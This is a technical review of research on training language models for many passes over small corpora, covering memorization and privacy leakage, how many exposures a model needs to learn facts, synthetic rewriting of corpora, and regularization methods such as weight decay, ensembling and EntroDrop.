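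Whether memorization comes before or after the end of useful learning depends partly on whether researchers measure its start or its completion. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained with their invented documents making up 5% of each batch, validation loss began to rise well before the strongest models could recite the last 50 tokens of every document. At 50% and 100%, the models appeared only to memorize the documents verbatim, with no period of improvement on held-out documents. Because the documents were the same at every weight, this suggests that a high weight can remove the useful period altogether.

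### An early warning and what it costs

A model can often reproduce parts of a passage before it can reproduce all of it. To detect this, Slack and Al Moubayed count how many four-, five- and six-token sequences from the true continuation appear anywhere in the model's output. A 20-token continuation contains 48 such sequences. If the model gets the first 10 tokens right and the rest wrong, it matches 18 of the 48, for a score of 38 out of 100. The strict test would count this passage as not memorized.

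One pass before the model memorized a passage, that passage usually scored well above the others. Slack and Al Moubayed therefore stopped training when the average score of the training examples exceeded 20. Across the six models in their main comparison, this rule cut average memorization from 18.4% to 8.3%. Task performance was 7.8% below the best the same models reached without it.

They consider this drop small, but it can be large compared with the gain the training was meant to achieve. In the Yale experiment, for example, another model, Llama-3-Instruct-8B, improved from 48.6% to 54.8% at naming the right diagnosis first. A 7.8% drop in performance would cancel most of that gain. Slack and Al Moubayed got better results by adding a penalty to the training loss for excessive confidence in particular token sequences. This reduced memorization to 5.5% and the performance gap to 5.0%,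 but it requires running the original model alongside the one in training. Measures of memorization can also help a developer decide which text to reuse, as in *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026).

### When near-total memorization accompanies better results

A model can memorize almost all its training examples and still improve at a task. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained base models on problems with long worked answers written by other models. Every run in the table below had 51,200 updates of one example each, so more passes meant fewer different examples. The table shows average accuracy on two mathematics competitions and a set of graduate science questions, with the share of training tokens for which the model's top prediction was correct in brackets.

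| Passes | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% (76%) | 15.0% (77%) | 8.4% (77%) |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% (92%) | 33.4% (92%) | 29.1% (96%) |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% (98%) | 37.6% (98%) | 25.7% (100%) |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% (100%) | 36.2% (100%) | 22.9% (100%) |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% (100%) | 30.4% (100%) | 12.4% (100%) |

For Olmo3-7B, accuracy levelled off once the model had nearly memorized its examples, and 128 passes over 400 examples were still far better than one pass over 51,200. The two Qwen models peaked at about the same stage and then got worse. Validation loss for Olmo3-7B rose substantially as the passes increased, so stopping at the lowest validation loss would have missed most of the improvement.

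*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports a similar result for a 14-billion-parameter model. When both runs used 640 updates and the same batch size, eight passes over 2,500 examples beat one pass over 20,000. Eight passes over all 20,000, with larger batches, did even better.

Much of the gain in the experiments by Kopiczko and colleagues came from learning to finish an answer. After one pass, Olmo3-7B reached the end of only 31% of its answers to the science questions within the limit of 30,000 tokens. After 16 passes over fewer examples, it finished 99%. Among finished answers, the share that were correct was 43% after one pass and 41% after 16. (This comparison may hide some improvement, since the model that finished fewer answers may have finished mainly the easier ones.)

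Two other results suggest that the training drew out abilities the models already had. Examples with wrong final answers worked about as well as examples with right ones, and repetition helped even when a model with only 0.6 billion parameters had written the examples. If the models were learning new mathematics, the quality of the examples should have mattered more. Kopiczko and colleagues offer this interpretation but leave the cause open.

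Training on raw domain text, such as clinical notes or Basque web pages, usually has a different purpose. The developer wants the model to learn content it lacks, and there may be no dormant ability to draw out. Results also differed in the continued pretraining on mathematics described earlier, where accuracy fell sharply after about 50 passes as validation loss rose.

The result is still a reason not to rely on validation loss alone, and the problem isn't limited to long reasoning. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) trained models on 5,000 examples of each of four business tasks. Validation loss was lowest at about two passes, then rose by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks by the eighth. Yet an automatic judge's scores for the answers held steady or improved. The same judge had helped to select the training examples, so it may favour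 models that imitate them closely.

In about half of the settings, later passes made the models worse at following general instructions, a skill this judge didn't measure. One model's score on a standard test of this skill fell from 0.73 after two passes to 0.34 after eight. When O'Neill and colleagues replaced some of the repeats with new examples and kept the amount of training the same, validation loss fell in every comparison, but people with a small corpus rarely have new examples to add.

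### Passages inserted a known number of times

In most experiments with repeated passes, the number of exposures and the time between them change together. To separate the two, *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into ordinary web text, each a randomly chosen 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. It then trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The insertions made up at most 0.08% of the text.

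The inserted items were chosen at random, so a lower loss on them must come from training on them. The table shows how often the larger model trained on 500 billion tokens has a lower loss on an inserted item than on one that was left out. A figure of 50% would mean no detectable memorization.

| Copies in training | Book passages | Biographies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 54% | 54% |
| 4 | 56% | 65% |
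| 16 | 73% | 90% |
| 64 | 99.6% | 100% |

Whether a passage counts as memorized depends on the test. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, Wikipedia passages with 4 copies had a significantly lower loss than passages left out of training, but verbatim extraction tests showed a difference only at 16 copies or more. A model can thus retain traces of a text before it can reproduce any of it verbatim. These traces may be enough to reveal that someone's record was in the training data.

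When the same number of copies was diluted in 500 billion training tokens instead of 100 billion, models memorized less on nearly all tests. Larger models memorized after fewer copies. When Wei and colleagues put all the copies into the first quarter of training, the final model showed no memorization, while copies in the last quarter were easier to extract than copies spread over the whole run.

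A small corpus in continued pretraining is at a disadvantage in both respects. In the shorter *Hubble* runs, 16 copies meant one exposure about every 6 billion tokens. A model that makes 5 passes over a 20-million-token corpus in a run of 2 billion tokens gets one exposure every 400 million tokens, all at the end of its training. Extraction should therefore begin well before 16 passes, as it did in the experiments with no general text, although nobody has repeated the *Hubble* design on a finished model. Kotha and Liang's models could train for 64 passes before overfitting, but they did not report extraction, so the 64-pass figure is not evidence about privacy.

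### What a private corpus can expose

In the Yale experiment, Li, Qian and colleagues kept the version of each model with the lowest validation loss, as most developers would. They collected 10,000 outputs from Llama-3-Instruct-8B and compared them with the original records, which still contained personal details. The outputs reproduced 3,192 items of protected health information, including 2,212 dates or ages and 901 names.

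A manual review of 200 of the outputs that overlapped most with the records found 30 protected items that the automatic detector had missed and 98 other sensitive details, such as a history of substance use or a death in the family. A model could guess some of these, such as a patient's sex, without having memorized anything. But since the detector missed items here, automatic removal of personal details before training is also unlikely to catch everything.

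That experiment used supervised training, but continued pretraining can have the same effect. Me-LLaMA-13B, which had continued pretraining on medical text including hospital notes, reproduced 30-token stretches from 15.3% of the notes tested, compared with 0.1% for the smaller Llama-2-7B without such training. In *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model with continued pretraining on biology tasks was given the first eight tokens of training answers and reproduced the next 16 exactly in 42.4% of cases. Some of these matches may not be memorization, because such answers can be formulaic.

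The model also trains more than once per pass on text that recurs within the corpus. Li, Qian and colleagues examined 400 passages that another medical model, Meditron-7B, had reproduced from clinical guidelines, and 192 were the same website disclaimer. Memorizing a disclaimer is harmless, but if a patient's history is copied into 10 letters, the model trains on it 50 times in 5 passes. Removing duplicates before training reduces the risk that the model memorizes such text, without changing the number of passes.

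Further training may not remove what the model has memorized. After supervised training on medical questions, Meditron-7B still reproduced 50 tokens from 7.9% of guideline passages, down from 8.9%. The *Hubble* models did forget text inserted early in training, but only after training on about 75 billion more tokens. Training on that much general text after the private text would probably also weaken what the model had learned about the domain.

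Copyright and privacy require different tests. For copyright, long verbatim passages matter most, because the law generally protects how facts are expressed, not the facts themselves. A model can breach privacy by revealing a single diagnosis in new words. When Wei and colleagues inserted differently worded versions of each biography instead of exact copies, the models could still supply the personal details. When each biography appeared many times, the larger model even did better with reworded versions than with exact copies if the questioner knew only the person's name.

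For a private corpus, the lowest validation loss is therefore a poor guide to how many passes to run. After every pass, a developer should also test extraction on training documents and on held-out documents of the same kind, including by prompting the model directly for names, dates and diagnoses. If these tests recover more information from the training documents than from the held-out ones before validation loss reaches its minimum, the developer has to stop early and accept a higher loss, remove more of the sensitive text, or restrict who can use the model.

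## How many exposures does a fact need?

A model that has memorized a passage verbatim may still fail to answer a question about it. Developers who want a model to know what their corpus contains need it to answer such questions, and more passes over the same text may not teach it to.

An exposure is one appearance of a fact in training, in any wording. If 20 documents each mention a fact once, one pass gives the model 20 exposures to it, while a detail mentioned once in a single document gets only one.

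### Reciting a sentence without knowing the fact

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography for each. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and works for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. Her name appears only in the first sentence. A model can recite her biography if, given the opening sentences, it names Meta Platforms as her employer. It can use the fact if it also correctly answers the question "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?"

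They trained models from scratch on the biographies, then on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them with questions about the other half. The models had therefore been trained on the format of the questions, but could have learned the answers only from the biographies.

After 540 passes over one biography per person, a model with 124 million parameters almost always predicted the first token of each fact in the biographies correctly. It answered only 9.7% of the questions. Making the model more than five times larger and running 1,350 passes didn't solve the problem. Changing the biographies did, with the model and training settings held the same:

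| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
| --- | --- |
| One wording, the same sentence order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One wording, one random sentence order | 4.4% |
| One wording, five random sentence orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, the same sentence order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to identify each fact from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. With one wording, the classifier could identify the employer only 2% of the time until just before the employer's name. The model had apparently linked Meta to the combination of birth date, home town and degree rather than to Anya's name, so a question that gives only her name lacks the cues the model needs to recall her employer. With five shuffled wordings, the classifier could identify nearly every fact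 before the biography had stated any of them. Because the order of the facts varied, the name was the only reliable cue.

Not every document needs rewriting. When Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five shuffled biographies each, accuracy on people with a single biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books didn't have this effect. Mixing questions about half of the people into the original training also raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, with only one wording of each biography.

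A finished model has already trained on text about many people in varied wordings, so it may learn better from a single wording than these models did. The risk is probably greatest for documents that follow a fixed template, such as laboratory reports, because every pass presents the same facts in the same order.

### How exposures fill a model's capacity

In a later part of the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many bits of knowledge models can store. A birth month, for example, is one of 12 possibilities and takes 3.6 bits, and all the facts about one person take 47.6. Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact and about 1 bit after 100.

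These numbers describe how many exposures it takes to fill a model trained only on biographies. They aren't a minimum for learning a single fact, and a model with plenty of spare capacity may need fewer.

The researchers also compared three ways of providing 1,000 exposures: repeating one biography 1,000 times, making 25 passes over 40 rewritten versions, and using a fresh combination of sentences almost every time. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter with all three methods, though slightly less with the first two. A model trained on one repeated wording stores nearly as much information as one trained on varied text, but it can hardly use that information to answer questions.

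Model capacity is unlikely to limit how many facts a model can learn from a small corpus. These biographies average 73 tokens, so a corpus of 20 million tokens would hold about 274,000 of them, containing about 13 million bits of facts. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 6.5 million parameters could store all of those facts.

Other text in the training run can make facts much harder to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven eighths of a run with biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared once or not at all. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model stored one twentieth as much about the people of interest as it did without the added text. With 1,000 exposures, it still stored less than a model with 100 exposures and no added text, by a factor of 1.3. Added text that repeatedly described the same 1,000 people did not reduce how much the model stored.

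Adding a special token to the start of each useful document reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and eliminated it at 300 exposures. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a website's domain name at the top of each page could serve the same purpose.

### A threshold for learning facts in a mixture

General web text creates a more severe problem. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with web text and trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They reordered and reworded each biography's sentences every time it appeared, so a lack of varied wording wasn't what hindered learning. They tested each fact by giving the model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and requiring the exact answer.

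For a model with 70 million parameters, 320,000 people and a run of 32 billion tokens, the results were:

| Weight of the biographies | Approximate exposures per person | Facts recalled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 200 | 0.4% |
| 25% | 250 | 0.8% |
| 30% | 300 | 7.3% |
| 35% | 350 | 27.5% |
| 40% | 400 | 40.4% |
| 45% | 450 | 58.1% |

Random guessing gives 0.44%, so at a weight of 20% the model had learned nothing about individuals. In a 410-million-parameter model trained on four times as many people, recall rose from near zero at a weight of 30% to 80% at a weight of 40%. Recall also jumped with model size. At a fixed weight, it stayed near zero until the models passed a certain size, then climbed above 60%.

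More training didn't make up for a low weight. At a weight of 20%, Gu and colleagues extended the 70-million-parameter model's run to 512 billion tokens, which gave it about 3,000 exposures to each person. Recall stayed near zero, although 400 exposures had been enough to learn 40% of the facts at a weight of 40%. So the number of exposures a fact needs depends partly on how much other text comes between them.

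The researchers also varied the batch size. Doubling it doubles the number of mentions of a given person in each update, but doesn't make those mentions more common in the text as a whole. The results followed the same pattern at all three batch sizes they tried. Batch size may therefore matter less for learning facts in a mixture than it seems to matter for overfitting.

### Why the facts arrive together

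Gu and colleagues explain the jump as a choice about how to use limited capacity. Suppose a model can store M bits in total, and the biographies have a weight of h. Storing one more bit about a person lowers the average loss by

h × p

where p is the probability that a prediction within the biographies depends on that fact. The same bit could instead store something about web text. If the loss on web text falls with capacity as C + A/M^α, as in the Chinchilla law, that use of the bit lowers the average loss by

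(1 − h) × α × A/M^(α + 1)

Training favours whichever reduction in loss is larger. A small model still has common patterns of web text to learn, so all its capacity goes to those. A larger model has already learned them, so learning more from web text reduces its loss by less. At some size, the facts become the better use of capacity. Because all the people appear equally often, this happens at the same model size for the facts about each of them.

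When h is small, the two reductions are equal at a threshold frequency proportional to 1/M^(α + 1). A fact must appear at least this often in the whole training run to be worth learning.

To test the formula, the researchers varied how often 100 groups of invented people appeared in the training data, then found the frequency below which recall dropped under 80% for models of several sizes. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of 1.152. The loss on web text gave α = 0.283, so the theory predicts an exponent of 1.283. With these exponents, a model ten times larger can learn facts 14 to 19 times rarer.

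They also found a rough power law in Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, using questions about Wikipedia topics. They had no counts of how often each fact appeared in training, so they used page views instead. This is weaker evidence, but it suggests that the relationship isn't limited to invented biographies.

Allen-Zhu and Li's results don't fully fit this theory. Their added biographies were too rare to be worth storing, so they shouldn't have competed for capacity, yet they made learning much slower. More exposures mostly overcame this slowdown, unlike in the web mixtures. Competition for capacity may explain why some facts are never learned from a web mixture, but unrelated text may also slow learning for other reasons.

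A developer training on a natural corpus may not see a sudden jump, because the facts in the corpus vary in frequency and cross the threshold at different times. The model could learn the common facts well and the rare ones hardly at all.

### Two ways to raise a fact's frequency

Gu and colleagues propose two remedies for a developer who can't increase the weight of the corpus without damaging the model's general abilities. The simpler one is to throw away part of the corpus at random. They tested this with 1.28 million people, a model with 410 million parameters and a weight of 20%:

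| People kept | Approximate exposures per person | Facts recalled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,280,000 (all) | 50 | 0.42% |
| 800,000 | 80 | 1.22% |
| 720,000 | 89 | 39.81% |
| 640,000 | 100 | 37.46% |
| 320,000 | 200 | 23.53% |

This remedy works by shrinking the set of facts. The weight and the length of the run stayed the same, so the model trained on the same amount of biography text, but each remaining person appeared in it more often. Increasing exposures from 80 to 89 was enough to cross the threshold.

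Recall then falls as the set shrinks further, probably because the scores cover all 1.28 million people rather than only those kept. No score exceeds the share of people kept, and with a quarter of the people kept, the score was just under 25%. If the scores do cover everyone, the model learned 94% of the facts about the smallest group and 71% of those about the group of 720,000. The drawback of shrinking the set is that the model learns nothing about the people left out.

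Random removal helped in continued pretraining too. Gu and colleagues trained a partly trained 1-billion-parameter model on 64 billion more tokens, with biographies of 2.56 million people at a weight of 20%. Removing half of the people raised recall from 0.39% to 32.94%. Doubling the weight instead damaged general ability so quickly that they stopped the run at 24 billion tokens, when recall was 4.66%.

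Their other remedy keeps every person but states the facts more briefly. They collected real Wikipedia biographies of about 275,000 people, added ten paraphrases of each, and wrote each person's name, birth date and occupation as a single short line. Because these lines use so few tokens, adding 10% to the corpus roughly doubled the frequency of each fact at the same total weight, and the model learned four times as many birth dates. Adding 30% roughly tripled the frequency, and the model learned 20 times as many.

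The biographies already had ten paraphrases when the model was learning them slowly, so varied wording alone doesn't get a fact over the threshold. At a fixed weight, adding paraphrases means fewer passes over each one, so the number of exposures to the fact stays the same. Shorter text fits more exposures into the same number of tokens. But these tests covered only the birth year and month, which a short line can state completely. An argument or a clinical judgement would be harder to compress.

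### Common facts first, rare facts later

The threshold describes what a model can learn by the end of training. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied the order in which a model learns. They trained a 44-million-parameter model on invented biographies, reworded each time they appeared, and measured the loss only on the tokens that state a fact.

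This loss fell quickly at first, as the model learned general patterns, such as that a birthplace is a city. It then plateaued at the level achievable by using every general pattern but no information about individuals. The model began to learn facts about particular people only after this plateau, whose length was almost proportional to the number of people.

During the plateau, the model was learning to direct attention to a person's name when it had to supply a fact about them. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had passed this stage, the plateau disappeared.

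Zucchet and colleagues then made some people appear more often than others in the training data. This shortened the plateau, because the model could learn how to recall facts from the people who appeared most often, but it learned facts about rare people more slowly. The uneven distribution gave a better final result when training time was short or there were many people, but an even distribution was better given enough time. Starting with a small group and later training on everyone equally did better still.

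A finished model should already attend to names, so it may not need another long plateau, but training it on new facts can erase old ones. When Zucchet and colleagues trained one of their finished models on new people, its recall of facts about the old ones collapsed within a few hundred updates, before it had learned much about the new ones. Its attention patterns hardly changed, so the new facts had probably overwritten stored associations. Replaying the old biographies reduced the final damage but didn't prevent the initial collapse. These were small models trained on one kind of fact, and a large model trained on varied text may forget less.

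### Rewriting a corpus instead of repeating it

In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tried to teach Llama 3 8B, an already pretrained model, the contents of a very small corpus of 265 articles and short books totalling 1.3 million tokens. They tested it on 4,609 multiple-choice questions without access to the texts. Further training on the original documents was ineffective.

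They therefore used GPT-4-turbo, a stronger model, to produce new documents with a method they call EntiGraph. The model first listed the important people, places and concepts in each text. It then received the text again with two or three items from the list and wrote about how those items were related. A book with 50 items has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, so even a short text can supply many different documents.

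The synthetic text came to 455 million tokens, 350 times the length of the originals. Accuracy on the questions rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of synthetic tokens. Each doubling added about the same amount, so the last 228 million tokens helped about as much as the increase from 1 million to 2 million. Training on all the tokens gave the model 80% of the improvement it would have gained from being able to consult the original texts.

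Simple paraphrasing worked less well. Extra paraphrases soon helped less, which Yang, Band and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety. A paraphrase usually keeps the original's structure, while a document about two characters can connect details that were chapters apart. This agrees with the biography experiments, where changing the order of the facts helped more than changing the words.

The method has drawbacks that repetition doesn't. Another model has to write hundreds of times as much text as the corpus contains, and it can introduce errors, although keeping the source in the prompt reduces that risk. A hospital would also have to process its private records with a model capable of writing the new documents. Because GPT-4-turbo is the stronger model, part of the gain may come from its interpretation of the books, not only from rearranging their contents.

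Later work has questioned whether rewriting goes far enough, but few studies have tested its limits directly. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) presents the same experiment, so it isn't an independent replication. In *MEMO*, Quek, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that paraphrases and extra question-and-answer pairs don't teach a model to combine related facts, especially facts from different documents. EntiGraph draws connections within one document at a time, so it could have the same weakness.

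They instead generate questions that combine several facts, sometimes from different documents, and train a separate small model on the answers. The main model queries the small one and its own parameters stay unchanged, so it can't forget anything. The criticism of EntiGraph is plausible, but they use it to motivate their design and don't measure it.

### What validation loss doesn't show

Validation loss can fall a long way before a model learns any individual facts. In experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, the first drop came entirely from learning general patterns, even though they measured loss only on the facts. Ordinary loss also includes all the surrounding words, which is why Allen-Zhu and Li don't use average loss to measure knowledge.

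Suppose a corpus states one rare fact in every 1,000 tokens, and each fact is one of 1,000 equally likely possibilities. A model that doesn't know a fact has a loss of 6.9 on it. Learning every fact perfectly would lower the average loss by only 0.007, about as much as the random variation between Kim and colleagues' runs.

That example assumes that the held-out documents mention the same facts as the training documents, but many held-out documents don't. If a patient's allergy appears in one training letter, learning it can't improve the model's predictions about other patients and may make them worse. Zucchet and colleagues found that as soon as their models began to learn facts about the people in their training data, they also began to give confident wrong answers about people who weren't in that data. Validation loss could therefore begin to rise while the model is still learning facts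 that the developer wants.

A better test is to ask about facts from the training documents in wordings the corpus doesn't use, and to report the results separately for facts mentioned 1, 10 and 100 times. The questions should also cover similar facts left out of training, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues' did. If the model correctly answers only the questions about common facts, rewriting the documents that contain the rare ones may be more useful than another pass over the same text.

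## Which changes to training keep later passes useful?

Rewriting a corpus with another model is expensive, and the owner of private records may not be allowed to do it. The alternative is to keep the documents and change how the model trains on them. Several changes delay overfitting or lower the loss the model reaches before overfitting begins. Most have been tested only on models trained from scratch. Strong weight decay is one of the most effective changes for those models, but it has done little for models that were already pretrained.

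### Weight decay

At each update, weight decay shrinks every parameter by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a coefficient that the developer chooses. With a learning rate of 0.001 and the usual coefficient of 0.1, that fraction is 0.01%. A parameter then stays large only if the training text keeps pushing it in the same direction. Patterns common to thousands of documents do this throughout a pass, whereas the wording of a single document does it once per pass. Strong decay should therefore erase memorized details faster than general patterns.

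When Kim and colleagues trained on 200 million tokens, the best weight decay coefficient was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2, about 30 times the standard value, for both 600 million and 1.4 billion. With the standard coefficient, the best loss was 3.75, and the largest model did worse than the 600-million-parameter model. With tuned weight decay, loss kept falling as the models grew, along a curve that levels off at 3.43. The standard recipe would need 2.1 times as much text to match the best single model trained with tuned weight decay.

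Lovelace and colleagues found that a coefficient of 1.0 instead of 0.1 cuts the overfitting constant P in their penalty law by about 70%. But in runs of a single pass, the stronger decay gave a higher loss at every compute budget. It therefore pays off only when the developer has a lot of computation for the amount of text. For 250 million unique tokens, their law puts the break-even point at about 3.2×10^18 FLOPs. They then trained the model size and number of passes that the law recommends for each coefficient and measured perplexity:

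| Unique tokens and FLOPs | Coefficient 0.1 | Coefficient 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 million, 5×10^18 | 700M parameters, 5 passes: 22.91 | 550M, 6 passes: 21.66 |
| 250 million, 1×10^19 | 3B, 2 passes: 23.13 | 1B, 6 passes: 20.34 |
| 500 million, 1×10^19 | 700M, 5 passes: 18.52 | 830M, 4 passes: 18.75 |
| 500 million, 3×10^19 | 5B, 2 passes: 18.16 | 2.5B, 4 passes: 16.63 |

Weight decay adds no computation apart from the trial runs needed to choose the coefficient, but its results in continued pretraining are disappointing. Kim and colleagues report that higher decay didn't help when they trained Llama 3.2 3B further on mathematics. Wang and colleagues tried coefficients up to 0.5 when they trained three finished models further on 20 million tokens of mathematics, and weight decay raised scores on mathematics tests by 0.2 to 0.9 points.

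The amount of weight decay may explain this. Wang and colleagues' learning rate peaked at 10^-5, and the training budget in this comparison allowed about 1,400 updates for the smallest model and fewer for the others. Under those conditions, a coefficient of 0.5 would shrink the parameters by at most about 0.4% over a run. In Kim and colleagues' larger models trained from scratch, a single update at the peak learning rate shrank the parameters by 0.3%. A much higher coefficient would be risky for a pretrained model. Decay pulls the parameters toward zero rather than toward their pretrained values, so it would erase earlier learning along with the memorized details.

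### Averaging several models

An ensemble is a group of models that train separately on the same corpus, with different random starting points or document orders, and whose predictions the developer averages to cancel some of their separate errors. In the random-feature theory of Yang and colleagues, the expected error of an ensemble of E models is

ensemble error = shared error + (single-model error − shared error)/E

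The shared error is the error that any two of the models have in common, and adding models doesn't reduce it. Late in training, the shared error stays bounded while the rest keeps growing, so an ensemble can train for longer before its error rises. The language models tested behaved similarly. According to the fitted curve, an ensemble of four reaches its lowest loss after about 45% more passes than a single model.

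With 100 million tokens of web text, an ensemble of four 85-million-parameter models reached a loss 0.16 nats lower than one model twice as wide, using the same amount of computation. (Losses here use the natural logarithm, so their unit is the nat.) These runs used no weight decay, which puts the larger single model at a disadvantage because it overfits sooner. Kim and colleagues made a fairer comparison by first tuning weight decay for the single models. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models still reached a loss below 3.43, the limit they had estimated for a single model of any size. Members of a large ensemble did best with twice as many passes and half as much weight decay as a model used alone, presumably because averaging removes some of the damage from overfitting.

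An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to train and run as a single model. Distillation trains one model to imitate the others, so only that model has to be run. Kim and colleagues had eight models of 300 million parameters generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on this text mixed with the original corpus. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model trained normally. But the new model trained on 33 billion tokens, ten times as many as in 16 passes over the corpus.

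Even a single model can serve as the teacher. A teacher with a loss of 3.71 produced a student of the same size with a loss of 3.44 when the student trained on both the original documents and generated text. With generated text alone, the student's loss was 4.07, so the original documents have to stay in the mixture.

*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to hundreds of passes. It raises and lowers the learning rate every two passes and saves a copy of the model at each low point. After a warm-up, each copy also trains to match the predictions of the one before it, and a small held-out set is used to choose each copy's weight in the final average. With a 1.8-billion-parameter model and 100 million tokens, the method took about 56 passes to match eight separate models that had used 256 in total. Loss fell to 3.003 after 256 passes and 2.987 after 960, so the last 704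 passes lowered it by only 0.016. The best result at 256 passes requires running 128 copies for every prediction and averaging them, which few developers could afford.

All these experiments trained models from scratch. Kim and colleagues also tested ensembling in continued pretraining, with a 4-billion-token sample of mathematical web text:

| Training of Llama 3.2 3B | Tokens read, all models together | Average accuracy on mathematics tests |
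| --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond pretraining | – | 24.3% |
| One pass over the sample | 4 billion | 30.6% |
| One pass, with batches an eighth of the size | 4 billion | 34.5% |
| Four passes, with the smaller batches | 16 billion | 35.8% |
| Four such models, predictions averaged | 64 billion | 40.4% |
| Eight such models, predictions averaged | 128 billion | 40.6% |
| Eight such models, parameters averaged | 128 billion | 41.3% |
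| One pass over the full collection | 73 billion | 39.2% |

Training on 4 billion repeated tokens thus worked better than training on 73 billion different ones, but the repetition itself contributed little. Three extra passes added 1.3 points, the smaller batches 3.9, and ensembling 4.8. The run on 73 billion tokens kept the larger batches, which may explain some of its disadvantage.

In the second-to-last row, the developer averages the parameters of the eight models into one, which takes no more compute to run than the original. This works in continued pretraining probably because all eight start from the same parameters and stay similar. When Kim and colleagues merged models trained from scratch, the merged model scored close to random guessing.

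### Hiding the tokens that are easy to predict

Overfitting affects some tokens more than others, but weight decay and ensembling treat all tokens alike. In Wang and colleagues' long runs, only the loss on unpredictable tokens rose again, and they concluded that later passes mostly reinforce what the model already predicts well. Their method, EntroDrop, hides some of the predictable tokens so that the model sees slightly different text on each pass and can't rely on the exact wording.

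Before training, the original model processes the domain corpus once and gives each token an entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens at that point. Low entropy means that the model is confident. The half of the tokens in each sequence with the lowest entropy can be hidden. At update j, the program draws a rate at random between zero and

upper limit = 0.1 / (1 + e^(−k × (j − j₀)))

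and hides each eligible token with that probability. The constant j₀ is roughly the update at which an ordinary run begins to overfit, which the developer estimates from a validation curve, and k sets how abruptly the hiding begins. The limit is close to zero early in training, 0.05 at j₀ and nearly 0.1 late in the run. Even then, the method hides only about 2.5% of domain tokens on average. It replaces the numbers that represent a hidden token with the average over the whole vocabulary, and leaves the general text intact.

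The gradual start matters because when Wang and colleagues hid tokens at the full rate from the beginning, the model learned more slowly and trailed an ordinary run in the early passes.

They tested the method on finished models, with 20 million unique domain tokens and 40% general text. The table shows average accuracy in percent:

| Method | Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, mathematics | Qwen3-0.6B, code |
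| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 44.5 | 54.1 | 50.6 | 29.0 |
| Weight decay | 44.7 | 54.5 | 51.6 | 30.7 |
| Hiding random tokens | 44.8 | 54.1 | 51.1 | 32.9 |
| EntroDrop | 45.5 | 55.0 | 51.8 | 33.0 |

EntroDrop's gain is about one point in mathematics and four in code. For code, hiding random tokens worked just as well as hiding predictable ones. The mathematics gains are uncertain because each score comes from the checkpoint that did best on these same tests, and because versions of EntroDrop on the smallest model score 45.5, 45.3 and 44.9 in different parts of the paper.

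EntroDrop's effect on overfitting is clearer. Validation loss was lowest after 50 passes with EntroDrop, compared with 25 in ordinary training. With EntroDrop's upper limit raised from 0.1 to 0.4, validation loss was still falling after 125 passes and reached the lowest value of all, but accuracy was only 42.7%, below the 44.3% of ordinary training in that comparison.

Calculating the entropies takes less computation than one training pass. The longer run needed to benefit from the delay adds more. EntroDrop left general abilities almost unchanged, but standard dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, cut the score for following instructions from 42.4 to 13.5, though it did better than ordinary training in code.

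### Changing the exercise on every pass

Chen and colleagues compared several ways of randomly altering the training text, using one model with 150 million parameters trained from scratch on 75 million tokens. They measured validation loss on unaltered text.

| Alteration | Lowest validation loss | Best number of passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Hide 15% of tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
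| Replace 15% of tokens with random ones | 3.841 | 28 |
| Reverse half of the sequences | 3.910 | 32 |
| Move a middle piece to the end in half of the sequences | 3.947 | 16 |
| Sometimes predict up to five tokens ahead | 3.870 | 60 |
| Replace 5%, reverse half and sometimes predict ahead | 3.805 | 68 |

Replacing tokens worked better than hiding them. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because the model must judge from context whether a replaced token belongs there, whereas a hidden token is obviously missing. Training the model to predict tokens further ahead helped only when it still mostly predicted the next token, which it did about 64% of the time in the successful version. When all five prediction distances were equally likely, the lowest loss was 4.016, no better than without the change.

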